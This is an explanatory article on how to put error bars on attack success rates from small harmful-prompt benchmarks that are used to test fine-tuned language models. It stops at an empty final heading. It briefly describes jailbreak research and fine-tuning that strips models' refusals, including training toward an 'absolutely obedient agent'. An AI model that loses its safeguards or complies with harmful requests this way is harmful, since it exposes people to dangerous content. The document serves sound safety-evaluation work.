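# Statistical uncertainty in small harmfulness benchmarks used to test fine-tuned language models

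## How attack success rates are measured before and after fine-tuning

A language model's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts to which the model gives a response that a judge, usually a second language model, labels harmful or compliant. Researchers measure the rate before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data, to see whether it has weakened the model's safeguards. Most of these studies use a few hundred prompts, so chance alone can move the result by several percentage points. The word "attack" comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, but researchers also use the term when the test prompts are plain requests.

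### Safety training and fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage doesn't teach it to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, so developers add safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) names the two most common techniques: instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's preferences between answers. A model trained this way will refuse some requests. For example, most models apologise and decline when asked for a racist tweet (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024, *SORRY-Bench*).

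Fine-tuning comes after safety training, and often someone other than the developer does it. A bank might fine-tune a chatbot on its own customer conversations, either by downloading the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or by uploading the conversations to the developer's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning changes the weights to fit the new data, and the model's refusals depend on those same weights. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why harmless data might weaken refusals. The model may forget part of its safety training, or training for helpfulness may conflict with it. The *starting model* is the safety-trained model before the fine-tuning under study. *Erosion* is a rise in a model's true attack success rate (ASR) caused by fine-tuning. The true ASR is the rate the model would show over all the requests that the test prompts represent.

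### One benchmark run

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly typical test in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, on Dolly and, separately, on Alpaca. Both datasets are public collections of ordinary instructions with answers, and the team used 14,624 pairs from each. Every run went through its data five times, and after each pass they saved the model's weights as a *checkpoint*, which is what a benchmark run tests.

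They then put the same 440 harmful requests to the starting models and to the checkpoints. A model writes its response one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model always takes the most probable token, so repeating the prompt should give the same response. Above zero, the software draws the token at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities (sampling), so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. Fraser and colleagues used temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and found values from 0.01 to 1.0 in earlier benchmark papers. Greedy decoding is the dominant choice in this field, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), although chatbots in everyday use mostly sample.

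Next the judge reads each request together with its response. Fraser and colleagues used the benchmark's own judge, a Mistral model that Xie and colleagues had fine-tuned on 2,640 examples labelled by people. It counts a response as fulfilment if it gives substantial help with the request and as a refusal if it gives none, regardless of whether it opens with an apology or "Sure". All judges make mistakes, but their rules differ. The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any response without one of them counts as a success. Looking for refusals makes less sense as safety training changes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, that aims for a safe output and not only a refusal, so a reply can be both helpful and safe.

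The last step is an average. Write 1 for each response that the judge labels harmful and 0 for each of the others. With *n* prompts and labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

ASR = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose attacks succeed 22 times out of 440 on the starting model and 66 times out of 440 on the fine-tuned model. The measured attack success rate rises by 10 percentage points, from 5% to 15%. Statistical analysis is needed to judge whether the true rate has risen, and by how much.

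Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that ASR is a share of prompts, not of responses. Where researchers draw several responses to each prompt, a common rule counts the prompt as a success if any response passes the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt then has about a 60% chance over 90 independent attempts, though the model is no less safe on any single attempt. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses 49 decoding settings per prompt and keeps only the worst response. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but the result is not comparable with a rate from one greedy response per prompt. From here on, ASR is based on one response per prompt unless the text gives another number.

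### The test sets

Six collections of harmful prompts turn up again and again in this literature.

| Test set | Prompts | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | Requests phrased as commands, some of them near-duplicates |
| HEx-PHI (2023) | 330; 300 since August 2024 | 30 in each of 11 categories, now 10 |
| HarmBench (2024) | 400 | Sorted by type of request (such as standard, contextual or copyright) and by topic |
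| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 | At least 50 in each category |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 | Ten categories; 55 prompts new, 45 from earlier sets |
| SORRY-Bench (2024) | 440 | 10 in each of 44 categories |

Putting an error bar on a published attack success rate requires the number of prompts tested, which readers cannot always infer from the benchmark's name. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, describes 500 harmful behaviours, while Beyer and colleagues count 520 in the set that researchers use. HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built for their fine-tuning study, started with 330 prompts. Its makers later withdrew the category on child abuse content, a revision that a footnote in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) dates to 19 August 2024. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and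 Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) appeared that December and still describes 330 prompts, and *GSPR* (2025) gives 330 in its text but 290 in a table. HarmBench counts usually differ because researchers select subsets. Beyer and colleagues ran one experiment on the 300 prompts that do not concern copyright and two others on the first 100, and *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes HarmBench as a set of 200.

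Most of these sets come from research on jailbreaks, which shapes their contents. *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 automated attack methods on 33 models. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) kept only prompts that the leading developers' latest models refused. This is sensible for testing jailbreaks, but it almost guarantees that a well-trained model will score close to zero before fine-tuning. Some sets also share prompts. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) took 18 of its 100 prompts from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, so a rise that appears on two of these sets is not fully independent evidence.

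*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) combines 1,840 prompts from four sources, including SORRY-Bench, into one test. Older prompt sets are still in use. For example, *DataShield* (2026) reports the attack success rate on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning and also tests on HarmBench.

### How the before-and-after comparison became standard

Later studies followed the approach Qi and colleagues used in October 2023. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could do only through the company's service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights they could change directly. They used three kinds of training data. The first was 10 to 100 openly harmful requests with harmful answers. The second was ten examples with no harmful content, which trained the model to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent". The third was benign data of the kind an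 ordinary customer might choose, which included Alpaca, Dolly and, for Llama only, LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images.

The researchers wrote HEx-PHI from the lists of prohibited uses in Meta's and OpenAI's policies. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, using the policy, the request, the response and a scoring guide. The "harmfulness rate" in their tables is the share of responses that scored 5, which makes it an attack success rate with a strict threshold. They set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness and used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) for the starting model and the fine-tuned one. The starting model's own rate varied with the system prompt, so if the prompt had also changed, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

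Fine-tuning on harmful data removed most refusals, which surprised people mainly because so few examples were enough. Fine-tuning on benign data also raised the attack success rate in every case, though by less, and researchers have kept returning to this result. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Benign fine-tuning often produces smaller rises than this, and error bars matter more when the rise is small.

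### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the share of heads will probably be near 50% but not exactly 50%. If you repeat the 100 tosses many times, the shares will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5 percentage points. This is the *standard error*, the standard deviation an estimate would have over repetitions of the same measurement. A formula gives it from the number of tosses and the share of heads, so you don't have to repeat the tosses.

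If a coin that may or may not be fair lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the *95% confidence interval* for its probability of heads runs from about 50% to about 70%. The method used to calculate this interval produces a range containing the true value in 95% of repetitions, which does not mean that this particular range has a 95% probability of containing it.

The *p-value* is the probability, assuming the coin is fair, of a result at least as far from 50 heads as the one observed. It is about 0.057 for 60 heads and about 0.035 for 61. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05 (the "5% level"), so 61 heads is significant but 60 is not. A p-value of 0.057 does not mean that the coin has a 5.7% chance of being fair.

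*Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 tosses will produce a significant result in only about 46% of attempts. With 200 tosses the power is about 79%, close to the 80% that researchers usually plan for. So a non-significant result from 100 tosses is poor evidence that the coin is fair, since the test would miss a bias of this size more often than not.

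Each prompt in a benchmark run can be treated as a coin toss, with a harmful response counting as heads. For 75 harmful responses to 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. They also tested a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts estimated from a chart. On StrongREJECT, o1 responded safely to 274 of the 313 harmful prompts and Claude to 247, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. On 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, o1 answered 232 and Claude 222. The p-value for this gap of four percentage points was about 0.12, so it could easily be due to chance.

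### Four sources of error and two questions

A coin-flip model leaves out much of the uncertainty in a measured attack success rate (ASR), which depends on chance or error in four places. A different set of 440 *prompts* on the same topics would have given a somewhat different rate. Above temperature zero, the *sampled responses* differ each time the same model answers the same prompts. The *training run* also involves random choices, such as the order of the data. These are fixed by a number called the training seed, and changing it produces a different checkpoint from identical data and settings. The *judge* mislabels some responses, and adding prompts need not average out these mistakes, since they may all lean one way.

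How much the training run matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. One possible question is whether a particular checkpoint is less safe than the starting model. A bank testing its customer chatbot is asking this question, because it will deploy one set of weights and doesn't need to know what another seed would have produced. Errors from the prompts, the responses and the judge all affect the answer.

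The other question is whether a training recipe (the data, method and settings used for fine-tuning) makes models less safe. The same recipe can give different results with different random seeds, so a single checkpoint is only one sample. Testing that checkpoint on ten thousand prompts would estimate its ASR precisely but wouldn't show how much the next run might differ. Fraser and colleagues measured variation in the test separately from variation between training runs. They ran the test five times on the same model to see how repeatable it was, and repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds to see how reproducible the loss of safety was. "Fine-tuning on Alpaca makes Llama-2 less safe" is a claim about a recipe, so it needs several training runs as well as several hundred prompts.

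## How precisely a few hundred prompts fix one attack success rate

The simplest error bar treats each prompt as an independent coin toss with one response. It includes variation from the choice of prompts and, above temperature zero, from randomness in the responses. It leaves out mistakes by the judge and dependence between prompts, such as near-duplicates, which usually makes the real error larger. This error bar is therefore close to a minimum, but it is often wide enough on its own to put a reported result in doubt.

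### The binomial standard error

A benchmark's *n* prompts can be treated as a random sample from a huge pool of harmful requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this assumption for language model benchmarks in general and describes the pool as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The model's true attack success rate (ASR), *p*, is its rate over the whole pool. A request drawn at random has probability *p* of getting a harmful response, even if some requests are harder to refuse than others. For example, the model might answer half of the fraud requests and none of the bomb requests.

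The label *y*, which is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, has an average of *p* over the pool. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Variances of independent draws add up, so the number of harmful responses to *n* prompts has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The ASR is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

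SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

*p* is unknown, so researchers use the measured rate *p̂* instead. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. This gives the usual 95% interval, *p̂* ± 1.96 SE, called the normal or Wald interval. The table shows the half-width, 1.96 SE, in percentage points.

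| Prompts | ASR 1% | ASR 10% | ASR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±2.0 | ±5.9 | ±9.8 |
| 330 | ±1.1 | ±3.2 | ±5.4 |
| 520 | ±0.9 | ±2.6 | ±4.3 |

Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Measuring a rate near 50% to within one point would take about 9,600 prompts, far more than any common test set contains. Low rates have narrower error bars in percentage points, but those bars are very wide relative to the rate. With 330 prompts, the uncertainty on an ASR of 1% is larger than the ASR.

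The standard error measures how much the attack success rate would vary across new sets of prompts drawn from the same pool, so it is above zero even at temperature zero.

For the earlier example of 75 harmful responses to 150 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of 4.08 percentage points. A measured rate of 50% is therefore compatible with a true rate of either 57% or 43%, though a defence that cut the true rate from 57% to 43% would be a real improvement. Beyer and colleagues use the example to argue that safety test sets are too small. They put the usual size at 100 to 500 prompts, but some of the studies they cite used only 40 or 50. At 40 prompts and an ASR of 50%, the half-width is 15.5 points. Beyer and colleagues also say that few papers report any uncertainty.

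### Why the normal interval fails near zero

Before fine-tuning, a well-trained model may give no harmful responses to 330 prompts. Then *p̂* = 0, the standard error is √(0 × 1/330) = 0, and the normal interval runs from 0% to 0%. This interval implies that the model would refuse every harmful request in the pool, which 330 refusals cannot establish.

The normal interval has an impossible, negative lower limit whenever a model gives one, two or three harmful responses on any of the common test sets. For example, Qi and colleagues measured a rate of 0.3% for Llama-2 before fine-tuning. That corresponds to 1 harmful response in 330, for which the interval runs from −0.29% to 0.90%.

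More seriously, the approximation that produces these absurd limits also makes the interval miss the true rate too often. An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows by exact calculation that the normal interval's coverage can be far below 95%, even in large samples. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at *n* = 591, then drops to 79.2% at *n* = 592.

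The drop comes from runs with exactly one harmful response. The interval for such a run has an upper limit of about 2.96/*n*, which is just above the true rate of 0.5% at *n* = 591 and just below it at *n* = 592. From *n* = 592 on, the intervals for these runs, which make up about 15% of the total, all miss the true rate. Runs with no harmful responses miss it at any *n*, because their intervals have zero width.

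The same calculation gives coverage of about 81% for a test set used in fine-tuning studies that has 330 prompts, if the true rate is 0.5%. With 100 prompts, the size of JailbreakBench, and a true rate of 1%, coverage falls to about 63%, because 37% of runs contain no harmful response. In that case, an interval labelled 95% would miss the true rate more than a third of the time, nearly always by making the model look safer than it is.

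A common textbook rule is to use the normal interval only if *np* and *n*(1 − *p*) are both at least 5, which for 330 prompts means a true rate of at least 1.5%. Brown and colleagues reject the rule because nobody can check it without knowing *p*, and because coverage can fall to 87.5% in large samples even when the rule is met.

### Three better intervals

Three other methods give sensible answers for low counts. In the formulas below, *x* is the number of harmful responses, *p̂* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96.

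**Wilson.** The normal interval calculates the standard error at the measured rate. Wilson's method, from 1927, asks of each possible true rate *p* whether the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that *p* itself implies. The interval consists of every *p* that passes. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

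For 0 of 330, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²) = 3.84/333.84, or 1.15%.

**Clopper–Pearson.** This method, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities in place of the bell curve. The upper limit is the true rate at which a count of *x* or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the true rate at which a count of *x* or more would have that probability. Software finds both from the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point below which a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution lies, the limits are

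B(0.025; *x*, *n* − *x* + 1) and B(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x*).

When none of 330 responses is harmful, the lower limit on the attack success rate is zero. The upper limit is the rate *p* at which the probability of no harmful responses, (1 − *p*)³³⁰, equals 2.5%. This gives *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/330), or 1.11%.

**Beta posterior.** A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about *p* before seeing the data. The usual choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Combining it with the data gives a Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1) distribution for *p*, and the middle 95% of that distribution runs from

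B(0.025; *x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1) to B(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1).

For 0 of 330, this gives an interval of 0.008% to 1.11%. It is a credible interval rather than a confidence interval, so if you accept the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it.

Here are the four methods side by side, with all limits in per cent:

| Harmful responses | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta (uniform prior) |
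|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 330 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1.15 | 0 to 1.11 | 0.01 to 1.11 |
| 1 of 330 | −0.29 to 0.90 | 0.05 to 1.70 | 0.01 to 1.68 | 0.07 to 1.67 |
| 33 of 330 | 6.76 to 13.24 | 7.21 to 13.71 | 6.98 to 13.76 | 7.22 to 13.72 |

The choice of method changes the limits by about half a percentage point at an ASR of 10%, which rarely matters, and it matters even less at 50%. For 75 of 150, Beyer and colleagues give an interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. They connect it with a uniform prior, but it is a Clopper–Pearson interval. The Beta posterior for that prior gives 42.1% to 57.9%, and the normal interval is 42.0% to 58.0%. Near zero, the three alternatives to the normal interval are all much better than it and differ little from each other.

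The Wilson interval covers the true rate less often than it should when that rate is extremely low. Brown and colleagues put the worst point at a true rate of about 0.18/*n*, where a 95% interval covers the true rate only 83.8% of the time. With 330 prompts, that is a rate of 0.05%. About 16% of runs at that rate will contain a harmful response, and even one puts the whole interval above the true rate. This error makes a model look less safe than it is, which is less worrying in a safety test than the normal interval's error of making a model look safer than it is.

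A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. Its coverage is often well above 95%, so the interval is usually longer than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", which seems a little harsh for safety work, where guaranteed coverage may justify a few tenths of a percentage point of extra length.

The Beta interval depends on its prior, and the effect is noticeable when there are no harmful responses. A uniform prior makes a true ASR of 90% as likely as one of 1%, which is implausible for a safety-trained model. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0% and 100%, and it lowers the upper limit for 0 of 330 from 1.11% to 0.76%. Brown and colleagues otherwise recommend the Jeffreys interval, but they consider its upper limit too low in this case and offer a modified version that uses the Clopper–Pearson value.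 They also set the lower limit to zero when the count is zero. Otherwise, the interval would never contain the true ASR of a model that refuses every harmful request.

For sets of more than 40 prompts, Brown and colleagues suggest Agresti and Coull's shortcut of adding two harmful and two harmless responses to the data, then using the normal formula. For 0 of 330, this gives −0.2% to 1.4%. The negative limit is awkward, but the method needs only a pocket calculator and its upper limit is conservative.

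If a test finds no harmful responses, the lower limit on the harmful-response rate can be above zero only if the method uses a prior. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of a harmful output. One temperature setting produced no harmful samples, so the lower limit was zero, while another produced four. The limits also jumped abruptly as samples came in. Similarly, in the table above, one harmful response in 330 raises the upper limit from about 1.1% to about 1.7%. One starting model's 0% and another's 0.3% can easily come from the same true rate.

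### The rule of three

When a test finds no harmful responses, an upper limit on the true rate is easy to calculate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no harmful response to *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately 3/*n* for all but the smallest samples.

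For 330 prompts the rule gives 0.91%, and the exact formula gives 0.90%. Both are lower than the 1.1% above because they are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the full 5% at the top because the rate can't be below zero. The two-sided equivalent is about 3.7/*n*. Either bound is fine as long as the researcher says which one was used.

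The rule is popular in medicine, where small trials often report that a drug had no serious side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for trials with few patients and warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives similar advice and limits the rule to samples of more than 30. It adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The equivalent question for a language model test is how well the judge detects harmful responses.

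Benchmark results near zero are common in research on defences. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that screens requests before they reach a model. The test used 320 harmful HarmBench prompts, rewritten by six jailbreak methods, and the ASR fell to near zero for two of the methods. Even zero successes in 320 prompts would leave a Wilson upper limit of 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 such requests would produce 1,200 harmful responses.

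Results for single categories are much less precise. HEx-PHI has 30 prompts in each category, so a category with no harmful responses could still have a true rate of up to 9.5%. SORRY-Bench has 10 per category, which raises the exact limit to 26%. Even if a model gives no harmful responses in 40 of the 44 SORRY-Bench categories, its true rate in any one of those 40 could still be one in five.

Carter and Woolson also solve the formula for the sample size a study needs. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, a test needs 299 prompts and no harmful responses. HEx-PHI now has 300 prompts, which is just enough. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 prompts, again with no harmful responses.

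### How the methods performed in simulation

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the methods on simulated benchmarks, for which the true rate is known. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval.) They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They then counted how many of each method's intervals contained the true rate. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave almost identical proportions.

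With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The interval did worse on smaller benchmarks.

The bootstrap also fell short. This method draws *n* results at random from the *n* observed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. Bowyer and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each benchmark and used the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. Resampling can't produce an outcome that isn't in the data. If all 330 responses are refusals, every resample will contain only refusals, and the interval will again have zero width.

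The coverage of Wilson and Beta posterior intervals stayed close to nominal at all four sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta posterior intervals, either of which takes a line or two of code in SciPy, a free Python library.

The simulation favoured the Beta posterior somewhat, because it drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran more simulations with other distributions, including one with true rates clustered around 17%. The Beta intervals were then too wide on small benchmarks, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

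The 92.5% is an average over all possible rates, and only about one in fifty of the simulated rates was below 2%. For a safety-trained model tested on 100 prompts, the 63% coverage calculated earlier is a better guide to how often the normal interval contains the true rate.

A year earlier, Miller had advised reporting the mean with its standard error and using the normal interval. Bowyer and colleagues disagree with him less than their paper's title suggests. They accept that the normal interval works with thousands of questions, but do not say how many are enough. For a fine-tuned model that answers a third of 330 prompts, either the normal or the Wilson interval will do. The starting model is usually the one that needs Wilson or an alternative. Since Wilson is just as easy to compute and works in both cases, there is little reason to use anything else by default.

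### Mean scores on a 1-to-5 scale

Some judges grade harm on a scale. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5, and *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) used a judge that scores from 1 (extremely harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Papers that use such scales often report the mean score, and the binomial formula doesn't apply to it.

The formula works for an ASR because a variable that is always 0 or 1 has a variance fixed by its mean. Once you know that the rate is 10%, you know that the variance is 0.1 × 0.9. On a 1-to-5 scale, the same mean can come from very different sets of scores. Suppose model A gets 45 scores of 5 and 285 scores of 1, while model B gets 180 scores of 2 and 150 scores of 1. Both have a mean of 1.55 over 330 prompts. Miller gives the general formula, which uses the spread of the scores themselves:

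SE = √(*s*²/*n*), where *s*² = [(*s*₁ − *s̄*)² + … + (*sₙ* − *s̄*)²] / (*n* − 1).

Here *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the scores and *s̄* is their mean. The standard error is 0.076 for model A and 0.027 for model B, so the 95% intervals are 1.55 ± 0.15 and 1.55 ± 0.05. When a paper reports only a mean score, readers can't calculate the error bar from the mean and the number of prompts, although they could do so for an ASR.

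Applying the binomial formula to such data, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, gives the largest standard error possible for a given mean. This is correct for model A, whose scores are all at the extremes, but almost three times too large for model B. Miller found this kind of mistake in Meta's technical report on Llama 3, which applied the binomial formula to scores that could take fractional values.

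If every response scores 1, the general formula for the standard error of the mean also gives zero, so the problem near the safe end of the scale remains. The mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the first may be a change of tone and the second the difference between vague and usable instructions. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* avoids that assumption by using the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the scores. But the test compares two sets of scores and doesn't give an error bar for a single set. For one model, it is simpler to report the share of responses that scored 5, with a Wilson interval. Models A and B have the same mean score, but that share is 13.6% for A and zero for B.

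## When test prompts are not independent or representative

The intervals above assume that each prompt is an independent, random draw from the pool of requests the researcher wants to know about. Real test sets break this assumption because many of their prompts resemble one another and because people chose the prompts instead of sampling them at random. The resemblance means that 440 prompts can give only as much information as far fewer independent ones. A formula can correct for that, but not for the way people chose the prompts.

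### Near-duplicates and shared categories

AdvBench's makers wrote 50 harmful requests and then, as *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* describes, generated more by showing an uncensored language model five examples at a time and asking for ten new ones. This method encourages similar prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored the similarity of every pair of prompts in the set and found that over 45% of the prompts were near-identical to at least one other (a similarity of 0.95 or more). At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 89% had a match, compared with just over 6% in an equally large sample of school maths problems and 16% in HarmBench.

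Similarly worded prompts reduce the information in a test only if the model also responds to them similarly. Two requests that both begin "Write a tutorial on how to" may get different responses if one concerns bombs and the other concerns tax. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, therefore estimated the number of separate groups in a test set from both the prompts' meaning and the models' responses. In four attack sets from Garak, a security-testing toolkit, the number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent samples. They also found milder clustering in HarmBench but did not calculate a factor for it.

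SORRY-Bench has fewer near-duplicates, because Xie and colleagues removed them, but models often respond in much the same way to all the prompts in a category. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-4o refused all ten requests for sexually explicit content and answered most requests for advice on adult topics. Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every request for legal advice, which most other models gave. When a model is this consistent within a category, its responses after the first few add little information.

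### The clustered standard error and the design effect

A *cluster* is a group of prompts whose results tend to agree, such as a category or a family of near-duplicates. Miller recommends a standard error from the social sciences that allows for this agreement. With *p̂* as the measured attack success rate (ASR) and *y* as the label of each response,

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + *C*/*n*²).

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, and *C* is the sum of (*yᵢ* − *p̂*)(*yⱼ* − *p̂*) over all ordered pairs of different prompts in the same cluster. A pair increases *C* if both responses are harmful or both are harmless, and decreases it if they differ. If the results within clusters are unrelated, the increases and decreases roughly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

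Suppose a model answers all ten prompts in 11 of SORRY-Bench's categories and none in the other 33. Its ASR is 25%, with an ordinary standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 6.5 points, the same as for 44 independent prompts, because the ten prompts in each category in effect amount to one observation.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

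A simpler formula shows how much clustering matters before anyone runs the test. Let every cluster contain *m* prompts, and let *ρ* (the intra-cluster correlation) be the correlation between the labels of two prompts in the same cluster. Each label has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each label also has a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*) with each of the *m* − 1 others in its cluster. Adding these up and dividing by *n*² gives

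variance of the ASR = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

The second bracket is the *design effect*. Dividing *n* by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. The table applies the design effect to 44 categories of 10 prompts and gives 95% half-widths in percentage points.

| *ρ* | Design effect | Effective sample size | ASR 10% | ASR 30% |
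|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 440 | ±2.8 | ±4.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 232 | ±3.9 | ±5.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 119 | ±5.4 | ±8.2 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a *ρ* of 0.1 as an example of modest clustering. For a model with an ASR of 30%, this means that the true rates of the categories have a standard deviation of about 14 points. A *ρ* of 0.3 means a standard deviation of about 25 points, which seems plausible for a model that refuses some categories outright and mostly answers others. Miller's result for MGSM, a maths test that has each question in ten languages, also implies a *ρ* close to 0.3. Clustering raised the standard error on that test by a factor of 1.88.

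Correlations are much higher when software generates questions from templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per underlying rule, and the correlation between questions from the same rule (*ρ*) is about 0.9. The design effect is therefore about 40, so its thousands of questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the half-width of the confidence interval grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

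To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, Miller applies the clustered formula to the change in each prompt's score. Clustering then matters only if the changes are similar within a category, for example because fine-tuning removed refusals about fraud but not about weapons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that clustering can alter conclusions even on a large test such as MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 knowledge questions in 14 subjects. Of nine pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard, four were too close for the test to separate reliably if the questions were treated as independent, and six were too close after allowing for clustering by subject.

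### Few clusters and low counts

The clustered standard error is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of clusters. HEx-PHI and JailbreakBench have ten categories each, so one unusual category can change the estimate a lot. A common partial remedy is to replace the 1.96 in the confidence interval with a larger value from the t distribution, 2.26 for ten clusters.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, in which each cluster had its own true rate that varied around an overall rate. The clustered normal interval contained the overall rate too rarely when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size, but it had an advantage because it matched the process that generated the data.

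The clustered formula has the same problem near zero as the normal interval. If a model refuses everything, every *y* equals *p̂*, and the standard error is zero. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula instead, because that interval requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside one from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, which gives each cluster its own rate drawn from a Beta distribution.

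A benchmark is more likely to miss harmful responses entirely when they occur in clusters. A model with a true ASR of 1% has a 1.2% chance of refusing all 440 prompts if the prompts are independent. Under a beta-binomial model with 44 clusters of ten prompts, that chance rises to about 5% for a *ρ* of 0.1 and 15% for a *ρ* of 0.3.

### What the interval is for

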